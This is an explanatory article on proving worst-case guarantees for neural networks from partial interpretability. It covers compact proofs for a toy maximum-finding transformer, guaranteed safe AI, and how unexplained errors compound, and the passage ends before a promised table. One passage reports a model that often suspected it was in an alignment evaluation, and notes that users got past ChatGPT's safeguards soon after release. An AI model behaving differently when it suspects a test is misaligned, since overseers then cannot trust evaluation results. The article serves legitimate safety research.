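# Bounding the Worst-Case Behaviour of Neural Networks That Are Only Partly Understood

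## What a worst-case guarantee says and what partial understanding leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. In the simplest design, the first layer multiplies those numbers by some of the weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, such as turning every negative result into zero. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it. The numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations. If the network picks one answer from a list, the last layer produces a score for each candidate, and the highest-scoring candidate is the answer. In a language model, the candidates are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

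A training procedure adjusts a neural network's weights until the network does well on example data, but the finished network comes with no description of the method it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply one by reverse-engineering the weights and activations into an algorithm that a person can follow. For large networks these descriptions are partial, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that safety guarantees resting on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Whether a partial description can ever be enough to put a limit on what the whole network will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried, depends a good deal on what sort of limit one wants.

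### Three kinds of claim

A toy network makes the differences easy to see. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Someone might claim any of the following about such a network:

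- **Every input:** on each of the 16,777,216 inputs, it names the largest number.
- **Average:** if all the inputs are equally likely, it names the largest number at least 95% of the time.
- **Test estimate:** it named the largest number on 9,990 of 10,000 random inputs, so it is probably right about 99.9% of the time.

A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or that the failure rate over a stated distribution (a rule for how often each input turns up) cannot exceed a stated number. So a proof of the average claim counts as one. That may look odd, but the averaging is only over inputs. The proof must hold whatever the unexamined parts of the network turn out to do. Gross and colleagues aim at claims of this average kind, which have the form

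E[s(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the network, t is an input drawn from the distribution, l is the correct answer, s is a rule for scoring the network's answer, and b is the number that the proof establishes. If s gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the accuracy.

An average-case claim can leave open which inputs a model gets wrong. A model with 95% accuracy on the toy task gives about 839,000 wrong answers, and all of them could be on sequences that contain the number 7.

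For the toy task, one can find the network's worst-case behaviour by running it on every possible input. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest input for which this was feasible. It is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

### What testing can establish

That leaves tests, which supply most of the evidence about large models. Suppose a network fails with probability p on a random input, and N independent trials turn up no failures at all. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest p still standing solves

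(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

After a thousand clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. Getting the bound down to one in a billion takes three billion clean trials, and a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail about once a day. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because if each mile counts as a trial, the 95% bound is three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

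The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, in which case the million miles would no longer represent current traffic. Nor does the bound protect against an adversary, because 3/N limits the share of inputs that fail, and a person looking for a failure needs only one. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

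It is especially hard now to rely on tests resembling real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A model may consider this without acting on it, but a clean test record can't show whether it did. A proof that covers every input avoids this problem because it covers both test inputs and real ones.

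### Features, circuits and ablation

A proof of that kind has to use information about the network's internals, which interpretability research describes using terms such as "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as a curved edge in a picture. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers say produces a given behaviour.

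*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a simple circuit from an image network as its example. The circuit is the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects a neuron that responds to curves to a neuron in a later layer that also responds to curves. The weights explain why the later neuron would respond when the earlier one does, but they don't prove that it will, because another neuron, an "anti-early curve detector", could react to the same curves and send a cancelling signal. ARC considers it reasonable to assume that there is no such neuron until somebody points one out, but a proof cannot make that assumption.

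The toy transformer also has a circuit, which uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give far more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. The attention is multiplied by about 3.4 each time a number increases by one. This is a sensible way to find a maximum, at least when the largest number is well above the rest.

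Researchers check an explanation like this by ablation, which means replacing the activations of some components with other values (zero, an average, or values from a different input) and seeing whether the behaviour remains. The circuit just described does not use the order of the numbers, so Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero. Mean accuracy across 151 trained networks went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

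This is good evidence that position hardly matters to accuracy, but it supports a guarantee less well than it seems to. The change in accuracy shows only the net effect of the ablation, which may have corrected some inputs and broken others, and even one ten-thousandth of the input set is about 1,700 sequences. On a network too large to check exhaustively, both accuracies would also come from a sample of inputs, so the 3/N limit would apply again.

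### The explained part and the remainder

A little algebra shows what a guarantee would need instead. Write f(x) for the list of scores that the network produces on input x, and g(x) for the scores that follow from the explanation alone. Call the difference r(x), the unexplained remainder. Then

f(x) = g(x) + r(x).

This is true of any network and any explanation, even a bad one, because r is whatever is left over. If the explained components interact with the others, r also includes the effects of that interaction, so it need not be the output of a separate group of components.

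Now make two assumptions:

1. No score in r exceeds R in size. That is, −R ≤ r_i(x) ≤ R for every candidate answer i and every input x in the set.
2. On the input x, the top candidate according to g, call it a, leads every other candidate b by more than 2R.

The network's own preference for a over b is

f_a − f_b = (g_a − g_b) + (r_a − r_b).

The first bracket is more than 2R. The second is at least −2R, which it reaches when the remainder subtracts R from a and adds R to b. The total is therefore above zero, and the full network also outputs a. So if g's lead is more than 2R, which we call the margin condition, the remainder cannot change the answer. If the margin condition holds on every input in the set and g's answers are all correct, the network's answers are all correct too.

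Suppose three candidates have explained scores of 7.0, 4.0 and 1.5, so the lead is 3.0. If R is 1.2, the required lead is 2.4 and the condition holds, because at worst the top score drops to 5.8 and the runner-up rises to 5.2. If R is 1.8, the required lead is 3.6 and the condition fails, because the top score could drop to 5.2 while the runner-up rises to 5.8, changing the answer.

In the failing case, we can no longer prove that the network gets this input right, but it may still do so. For example, the real remainder might add 1.8 to both candidates, which would leave the lead unchanged.

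A partial explanation can be enough for the condition, which requires knowing how large r can get but not what r computes or why training produced it. The limit on r's size must hold on every input in the set, whereas explanations are usually judged on typical inputs. Suppose each score in the remainder has size 0.1 on almost every input and 50 on one input in a billion. Its average size is then 0.10000005, and the explanation would look excellent in any feasible experiment, but the R in the margin condition is 50.

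Measuring r on a sample does not solve this problem, because inputs outside the sample may have larger remainders. A guarantee requires deriving R from the weights, which means turning the explanation into a proof. According to ARC, the basic difficulty is that a proof must account for every way the parts of the network could affect one another, including ways that are incidental to the behaviour in question. A good account of g may not help at all with these interactions.

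### What the guarantee is about

A proof covers only the exact property and the exact set or distribution of inputs in its specification. Suppose we prove that the toy network is right 95% of the time when all sequences are equally likely. This is of little use to someone who mostly enters near-ties such as 41, 42, 40, 41, because the errors might be concentrated among near-ties, and that user would then see an error rate well above 5%.

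The specification takes one line for the toy task, but writing one for the systems that people worry about is a research problem of its own, and the proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" has made it the subject of a long-running argument. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers of powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

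The proposal has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or at least to bound the probability of harm. The network can stay unexplained because the verifier can check individual outputs instead. This bypasses the remainder r, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

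Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification can be hard to write. One example is the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it and the world they live in, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which brings back the interpretability problem that checking outputs was supposed to avoid. "Harm" is also vague, and anyone writing a formal definition would have to take a side on borderline cases where people disagree.

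In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. Another objection concerns the Perseverance Mars lander, whose onboard software came with a formal guarantee that covered errors in the program but not the landing.

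*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both objections. It argues that the world model does not have to be exact if it errs in the safe direction, which specialists call sound overapproximation. For instance, guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a human body. One could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pairing might let it in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The margin condition works in the same way. With a cautious value of R, it rejects some answers that were fine but never passes one that the remainder could flip. The virus check also shows how narrow a specification can be, since it would pass a virus that wipes out crops but does not infect people.

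The reply's author concedes that the approach suits chatbots less well than electrical grids and supply chains, because natural language is so open a domain that "formally specifying safety seems intractable". This is a substantial concession, since language models are among the networks whose rare failures cause the most concern. It doesn't rule out proving narrower properties of a language model, but that would require a separate argument that those properties are the ones that matter.

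Interest in such guarantees has continued, with more modest targets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions. One route is to extract algorithms that a network has learned and rewrite them as verified code. The document compares this to how a physicist could write down a method for steering a rocket but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. This approach discards the unexplained part of the network instead of bounding it, and so loses any ability that depended on that part.

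The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this area under the name Safeguarded AI. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA cancelled the strand that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for such systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA moved £18m from fine-tuning machine-learning models to mathematical tools because AI had progressed faster than it expected. It also now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which a checker stands between the AI and the world. Neither reason concerns whether the proofs would work. The programme now emphasises cybersecurity, where people can often write down exactly what they want a proof to establish, as they can for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

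## Turning a partial explanation into a proved bound

Finding the largest of four numbers is an exactly specified task, and the networks that perform it are small enough to run on every input. This makes it a good test of turning an explanation into a proof, because one can compare the accuracy a proof guarantees with the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees, and applied them to all 151 of their networks. One strategy proves an average accuracy of about 95%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%, using roughly one four-millionth of the computation needed to check every input. The strategy that uses the least computation proves only 28%.

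### A program and an argument

Each proof has two parts. One is a computer program, C, that takes in a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number is never higher than the network's true average score:

C(M′) ≤ E[s(l, M′(t))] for every network M′ of this design.

Running C on a particular network M then gives the b in the theorem E[s(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

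Because Q holds for all possible weights, it does not depend on the explanation being right. C would correctly return a number near zero for a network with random weights. The explanation only guides the choice of C, so a mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound but never a false one. This is a good reason to combine interpretability with proof, since researchers can easily be wrong about how a network works.

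Gross and colleagues wrote C as ordinary code and Q on paper. Q is short compared with the record of everything C computes, so they measure a proof's length by the amount of computation C requires. They report this as a number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and as a formula for how that number grows with the size of the network and its input.

The work of finding a proof does not count towards its length. Jason Gross, the lead author, explained in an interview (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*) that a compact proof is quick to check, however long someone spent studying the network beforehand. A proof may also include numbers that were very hard to find, as long as C can check them with little computation.

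Strictly speaking, the proofs are incomplete, because Q is about exact real numbers, while C and the network both run on a computer that rounds its results. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but leave this to future work.

Proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy does not require understanding the network. A bound of 0% holds trivially, and running the network on every input and counting the correct answers gives the exact accuracy. Checking only some of the inputs gives bounds in between. If the network is found to be right on half of all possible inputs, for example, its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever it does on the other half. The bound from checking therefore rises in proportion to the computation used, up to the true accuracy. An explanation is useful for a proof if it yields a higher bound than checking would for the same amount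 of computation.

### Pessimal ablation

A proof has to assume worse conditions than an ordinary ablation does. Gross and colleagues describe the proof as a pessimal ablation, in which the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out take whatever values would reduce performance most.

C does this for whole groups of inputs. It computes the explained part of the network for the group and assumes the worst case for everything else. If the correct answer still gets the highest score, the network must be right on every input in the group, because its real activations cannot be worse than the assumed ones. Otherwise, C counts every input in the group as an error, even though the network may get all of them right. The margin condition is a simple case of this method.

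The worst values may be ones that no real input could produce. C might combine the most harmful effect of the numbers' order with the most harmful effect of the numbers themselves, even though no sequence has both. Gross and colleagues call this a relaxation. The proof then covers some impossible cases as well as the real ones, which can lower the bound but never raise it. However, the relaxation also ensures that the worst case is always in one of a few known places, so C can check those without a wider search.

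C then adds up the groups, weighting each by its probability. This makes the distribution of inputs easy to change, since only the weights change. The user who mostly enters near-ties could get a bound for them from the same proof, but it would probably be a poor one because the explanation is least decisive on those inputs.

### What the network computes

The networks have a single layer containing only one attention head. Each number from 0 to 63 has a learned vector of 32 values, and the network adds another vector for the number's position in the sequence. The attention head then compares the last number with all four numbers and divides its attention among them in shares that add up to one. Training used 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the possible inputs, and the 151 networks differ only in the random seed.

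With so few parts, the whole computation multiplies out into a handful of tables. Leaving aside the effects of position, the score of a candidate answer c on the sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

score(c) = α₁·OV(t₁, c) + α₂·OV(t₂, c) + α₃·OV(t₃, c) + α₄·OV(t₄, c) + D(t₄, c),

where the attention shares are

αᵢ = exp(QK(t₄, tᵢ)) / [exp(QK(t₄, t₁)) + … + exp(QK(t₄, t₄))].

Softmax turns the values in the QK ("query–key") table into shares of attention, so this table determines how much attention each number gets. The OV ("output–value") table determines what a number adds to each candidate's score once it has attention. The D table describes the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without going through the attention head. Each of these tables has 64 × 64 entries. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position on attention and on scores.

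Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm by looking at the tables of one network and then confirmed it on the other 150. The QK values hardly depend on the last number, and rise by about 1.236 each time the attended number goes up by one, which is why attention is multiplied by about 3.4 per step (e^1.236 ≈ 3.44). The OV table copies the attended number by raising that number's score, on average by about 22 more than it raises any other candidate's. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path's entries are small, around 2.5 in size.

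These small terms can change the result when the largest numbers are close. If we ignore position, a sequence with one 50 and three 49s splits attention in the ratio 3.44 : 1 : 1 : 1, so the 50 gets 3.44/6.44, or about 53%, and the three 49s share the other 47%. If each number pushes its own score 22 points above the other's, then 50 beats 49 by only (0.534 − 0.466) × 22 ≈ 1.5 points. A 2-point advantage for 49 in the direct path would reverse the result.

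If the three 49s are replaced with 47s, the ratio becomes 3.44³ ≈ 41 to 1, the 50 gets 93% of the attention, and its lead is about 19 points. A proof can use loose estimates for inputs like this one, and most of the shorter proofs work by using loose estimates where they weaken the bound little.

### The brute-force proof

In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and returns the share it gets right. Q is trivial, because that share is the accuracy by definition. The bound is therefore exact, and averages 0.9992. Gross told Filan that the check takes a minute or a minute and a half.

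Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work of brute force by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### The cubic proof

A shorter proof has to cover many sequences with one check. Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most one distinct number besides the largest and the last. The sequence 10, 20, 50, 30 is not pure, because it contains both 10 and 20 besides its largest number, 50, and its last, 30. It has two pure neighbours: 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the network is right on both neighbours, it must also be right on the original sequence.

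The reason is a fact about averages. Pick any wrong answer, and let v(t) be how far attending to the number t favours that answer over the correct one. Let w(t) be the weight exp(QK(30, t)) that t receives before the weights are scaled to add up to one. Write V for the total of w·v over the 50 and the 30, and W for their total weight. Ignoring position again, the attention head favours the wrong answer on the mixed sequence by

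[V + w(10)v(10) + w(20)v(20)] / [W + w(10) + w(20)].

On the pure neighbours, the corresponding amounts are

[V + 2w(10)v(10)] / [W + 2w(10)] and [V + 2w(20)v(20)] / [W + 2w(20)].

Adding the numerators of these two fractions gives twice the numerator of the mixed fraction, and adding their denominators gives twice its denominator. The mixed fraction therefore lies between the other two, just as a batsman's average over two seasons lies between his averages for each season. The direct path contributes the same amount in all three cases because the last number is the same. So the wrong answer cannot do better on the mixed sequence than on whichever pure sequence favours it more. Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax.

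The full proof also has to account for position. C assumes the numbers come in the order that is worst for the correct answer, and it adds the position effect on scores as if the most harmful position received all the attention. This loosens the bound only slightly because the position effects are small. Treating the numbers themselves the same way would reduce the proved accuracy to 0%, because the proof would assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful number and that the network ignores the largest one. The proof therefore has to track how attention actually depends on the numbers.

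C saves work when it counts sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and two other places hold numbers below 50. C checks 50 pure cases, one for each number from 0 to 49. If 48 of them pass, the two places can hold any combination of those 48 numbers, and the 50 can be in any of the first three positions. The 50 checks therefore prove 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences correct. The whole task requires about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, and each case takes little computation because C computes the tables in advance. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is why Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

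On average, the proof establishes an accuracy of at least 0.9531 using about 2²⁵ operations, whereas brute force would take an estimated 2⁴⁷. With only 2²⁵ operations, brute force would prove an accuracy close to zero. The proved bound is 4.6 percentage points below the networks' actual accuracy, a gap of about 770,000 sequences that the networks get right but the proof cannot certify.

The result is also stronger than an average. C computes its total by certifying specific groups of sequences, and the network is right on every sequence in a certified group. A user could check whether an input belongs to a certified group and be suspicious of the network's answer if it doesn't.

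Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. There are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers, too many to check one by one, but the method still works. The cubic proof established lower bounds on accuracy that averaged 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for the three lengths, in under two minutes. For sequences of 20 numbers, random sampling gives a closer estimate of the true accuracy, about 99.5%, but doesn't prove it.

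### The sub-cubic proofs

Gross told Filan that to shorten the proof further, one chooses the desired length and then works out which computations fit within it. If the amount of computation may grow only with the square of the vocabulary size, C can consider every pair of numbers, such as each largest number with each last number, but not every combination of three. At each step it has to ignore some distinction that was kept in the cubic proof. The explanation is useful here because it suggests which distinctions the network hardly uses.

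One of these is the identity of the small numbers. The proof sets a gap g, usually between 1 and 5, and groups all the numbers that are at least g below the largest. C assumes that they draw as much attention, and do as much harm to the scores, as any number in the group could. Gross and colleagues justify this with measurements on one network. If a smaller number received as much attention as the largest, it could typically help some wrong answer by about 43 points. The number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces the harm to about 13 points. The harm falls to about 1.1 points for a number three below the largest, and about 0.3 for a number four below. The largest number usually gives the correct answer a lead of at least 7 points, so it makes little difference which small number is in the input if it is three or more below the largest.

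C counts a sequence as an error if one of the other numbers falls inside the gap. For the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this counts about 6.9% of all sequences as errors, including near-ties that the network answers correctly.

The proof contains a table of gaps, one for each combination of the largest number, the last number and how many of the numbers are smaller than the largest. Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the entire brute-force proof. This does not affect the proof's length, since C can verify the table with little computation, and a badly chosen gap would only make C certify fewer sequences. But a network too big for brute force would require a faster way to find the gaps, which Gross and colleagues expect to be easy to develop.

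The budget also prevents C from adding up effects that involve three numbers. The largest number's OV contribution depends on that number and the candidate answer, while the direct path depends on the last number and the candidate answer. C can find the worst case of each separately, but the two worst cases may involve different candidates.

An invented example shows how taking the worst cases separately loosens the bound. Suppose the correct answer has two rivals, 20 and 60. Depending on the last number, the direct path puts the correct answer 10 or 11 points ahead of 20, and 9 or 10 points behind 60. The attention head puts it at most 8 points behind 20 and at least 12 points ahead of 60. The correct answer therefore always wins by at least 2 points, because 10 − 8 = 2 and −10 + 12 = 2. Taking the two worst cases separately gives −10 − 8 = −18, which combines the direct path's effect on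 60 with the attention head's effect on 20, and C would have to record an error.

In this example, the direct path depends a great deal on the rival and hardly at all on the last number. C can therefore average it over the last numbers, which gives 10.5 for the rival 20 and −9.5 for the rival 60, and add these averages to the attention head's figures before looking for the worst case. The sums are 10.5 − 8 = 2.5 and −9.5 + 12 = 2.5. The direct path is never more than 0.5 below its average, so the correct answer wins by at least 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the true figure. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. In general, if f(x, y) varies little with x and f̄(y) is its average over x, then

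min[f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min[f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min[f(x, y) − f̄(y)],

and neither term on the right involves more than two variables. Without the trick, the basic sub-cubic proof establishes an accuracy of 0.349. With it, the figure is 0.702, for about the same number of operations.

Another saving comes from the QK table. If attention depended only on the size of the attended number, every row of the table would be the same, and 64 numbers would describe it as well as 4,096. The real table is close to this. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into simple layers ordered by size, gives a first layer of size about 7,800 and a second of only about 13. Each layer has "rank one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. C can use the first layer exactly and bound the rest, as the margin condition does with R.

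This saves work only if C never computes the full table, which is the product of four matrices. C has to bound the remainder from the separate matrices instead, and this step loses most of the accuracy because small errors in each matrix might reinforce one another when the matrices are multiplied. The low-rank QK proof establishes an accuracy of at least 0.284 with a standard bound based on the SVD alone, and at least 0.675 with a sharper bound that uses only differences between entries in the same row.

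For the direct path, the SVD limit alone gives 0.0000034, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. These are probably sequences of four identical numbers, such as 50, 50, 50, 50, where attention makes no difference. The row-difference limit raises the result from 0.0000034 to 0.633.

The 100 sub-cubic strategies combine ten ways of limiting the error in attention with five ways of handling the direct path, and each combination is used with or without the mean+diff trick. The table gives the main results, averaged over the 151 networks. In the formulas for the amount of computation, v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the length of the sequence (4) and d is the length of the network's internal vectors (32).

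| Proof | Growth of cost | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
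| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

In the last two rows, C never multiplies the attention matrices together, even in part, so the computation needed to check the QK circuit is only proportional to the number of weights. This kind of proof would be practical on a large network, but it loses most of the bound. It also saves no computation here compared with the other sub-cubic proofs. They all take between 2²¹ and 2²² operations, because with a vocabulary of 64 the terms they reduce are already small.

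The term v²d, which appears in every sub-cubic row, comes from multiplying out the OV table. Gross and colleagues know that the table copies, but not how the weights make it do so. Copying all 64 numbers perfectly would take 64 independent dimensions, and the network's vectors have only 32, so the network must be using some approximation that nobody has described. Without a description of that approximation, C has to compute the table in full.

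### More understanding, lower bounds

The last column of the table gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, which Gross and colleagues define as the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary rule that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ parameters. The cubic proof relies on the network being made of five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4. Together they hold 12,800 numbers, or roughly 2¹⁴.

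To see whether understanding a network helps to prove better bounds, one has to compare proofs of similar length. Across proofs of all lengths, those that leave fewer dimensions unexplained tend to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of several groups reverses when one pools the groups. The proofs that leave less unexplained also tend to be shorter, and a shorter proof has to discard more detail about the network.

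They did this using the 151 networks. Some have a QK table that is very close to rank one, which makes the rank-one description more faithful. If faithfulness helps, the same proof strategy should give tighter bounds for these networks, and it does. Tightness here is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy. For the strategy with the clearest trend, tightness rises by about 2 percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio between the sizes of the table's first and second layers. This accounts for 41% of the variation between networks. On the other tasks, which have longer sequences and in one case a larger vocabulary, the share ranges from 22% to 42%. The relationship holds but is loose, and it concerns only one part of the network. The mean+diff trick is a more striking example, since it uses the fact that some tables barely vary in one direction to double the bound at equal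 proof length.

Because of this connection, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A tighter bound reflects a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof reflects a simpler one. Gross told Filan that the project started as an attempt to get proofs and became a way to measure explanations because proofs about large models were hard to obtain. He also expects AI systems to produce many explanations, and wants a score they can't raise by cheating. A wrong description of a neuron, however plausible, won't improve a bound that C has to compute from the weights.

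However, the bound is a severe way to grade an explanation, because an explanation can be correct in everything it covers and still score badly if what it leaves out is harmless but hard to limit. This happens with the sub-cubic proofs. The networks do find the largest number by the method described, yet the bounds on their accuracy range from 70% down to 28%.

### From the toy task to larger models

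A language model differs from these networks in nearly every respect that matters to the proofs. It has dozens of layers, while the convexity argument covers a single softmax. Most of its weights are usually in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that apply a nonlinear rule to each position separately, and the networks Gross and colleagues studied had none. Its vocabulary is about a thousand times larger, so even a computation that grows with the square of vocabulary size becomes heavy. In the toy task, Gross and colleagues also knew exactly what the network was supposed to do before they looked for a method. They acknowledge that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs, although the work confirmed details, such as how little the direct path depends on the last number.

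They also had to design each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up co-authored by Gross, identifies this as the main obstacle to using the method more widely and outlines a way around it using crosscoders. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features, and a crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once with a shared set of features. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would apply to any network that has one, so nobody would need to write a new argument for each task.

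The proposed proof computes the performance predicted from the features alone, then bounds how far the network's real activations can be from the features at each layer. Following every input through every layer would take at least as much computation as running the network, so the proof considers each feature separately and counts any interaction between features as error. In the MLP layers, it keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron.

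The follow-up measured how much this leaves out, using a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total size of the features' effects on a neuron. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bound is informative for a single MLP layer, but the error terms for the complete model are still too large to prove anything about its performance.

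## How small unexplained errors add up to a useless bound

Error terms can spoil a proof even when each one is tiny. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small contributions to a score, each either +0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are as random as coin flips, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 in size. If the signs all agree, the size of the total is 10.

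A proof has to allow for a total error of 10 unless it includes a reason why the signs disagree. If independent coin flips set the signs, the total would exceed 0.5 less than once in a million tries, but training chose the weights and may have lined the errors up. Adding up the 10,000 contributions would show whether it did for one input, but the contributions usually change with the input, so the check would have to be repeated for every input, which is brute force. For n errors, the worst case is √n times the typical total, so with a million errors it is a thousand times the typical total.

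Gross and colleagues call these unexplained errors structureless noise, and identify the way they compound as a key obstacle to short proofs about how a network behaves on all its inputs.

### Errors that multiply

Errors also multiply, because each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before. Take four matrices (tables of numbers, such as the weights of a layer) that the network applies one after another, and write each as a known part plus an error:

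M₁M₂M₃M₄ = (A₁ + E₁)(A₂ + E₂)(A₃ + E₃)(A₄ + E₄).

Multiplying this out gives 2⁴ = 16 products. One of them, A₁A₂A₃A₄, is what the explanation predicts. Each of the other 15 contains at least one error: four contain one, six contain two, four contain three, and one (E₁E₂E₃E₄) contains four.

A short proof cannot afford to compute all of these, so it limits their size with norms. A norm is a single number for how large a matrix is, and the useful ones obey the rule ‖XY‖ ≤ ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖. If each known part has norm 10 and each error has norm 1, the 15 products add up to at most

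4 × 1,000 + 6 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 1 = 4,641,

while the limit on the known product is 10,000. An error of 10% in each matrix has become an error of up to 46%. With ten matrices the figure is 1.1¹⁰ − 1, or 159%, and with fifty the possible error is more than a hundred times the limit on the known product.

The true error is usually far smaller than the bound, because the norm rule is exact only when consecutive matrices stretch the same directions the most, and unrelated matrices rarely do. But the obvious way to show that these directions differ is to multiply the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid.

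### A nearly perfect explanation with a poor bound

Small unexplained errors add up badly in the QK table of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The table is so close to rank one that "larger numbers get more attention" describes it almost perfectly, but the shortest proofs have to check this description without multiplying the four matrices whose product is the table.

Gross and colleagues first split the one or two largest rank-one pieces off each matrix. This produces 36 products instead of 16, but 35 of them contain a rank-one piece, so they are themselves rank one and easy to compute exactly. The last is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries look like noise and roughly follow a bell curve.

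The proof needs a limit on how much this remaining product can change the attention. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row has no effect on the softmax, so only differences within a row matter. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest such difference is 1.85. The table's entries rise by about 7 each time the attended number goes up by one (the earlier figure of 1.236, before the network divides by √32). The noise therefore changes attention by at most about a quarter as much as raising the attended number by one, which hardly matters. The table below shows the bounds that different methods can prove on this difference, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the network's internal vectors.

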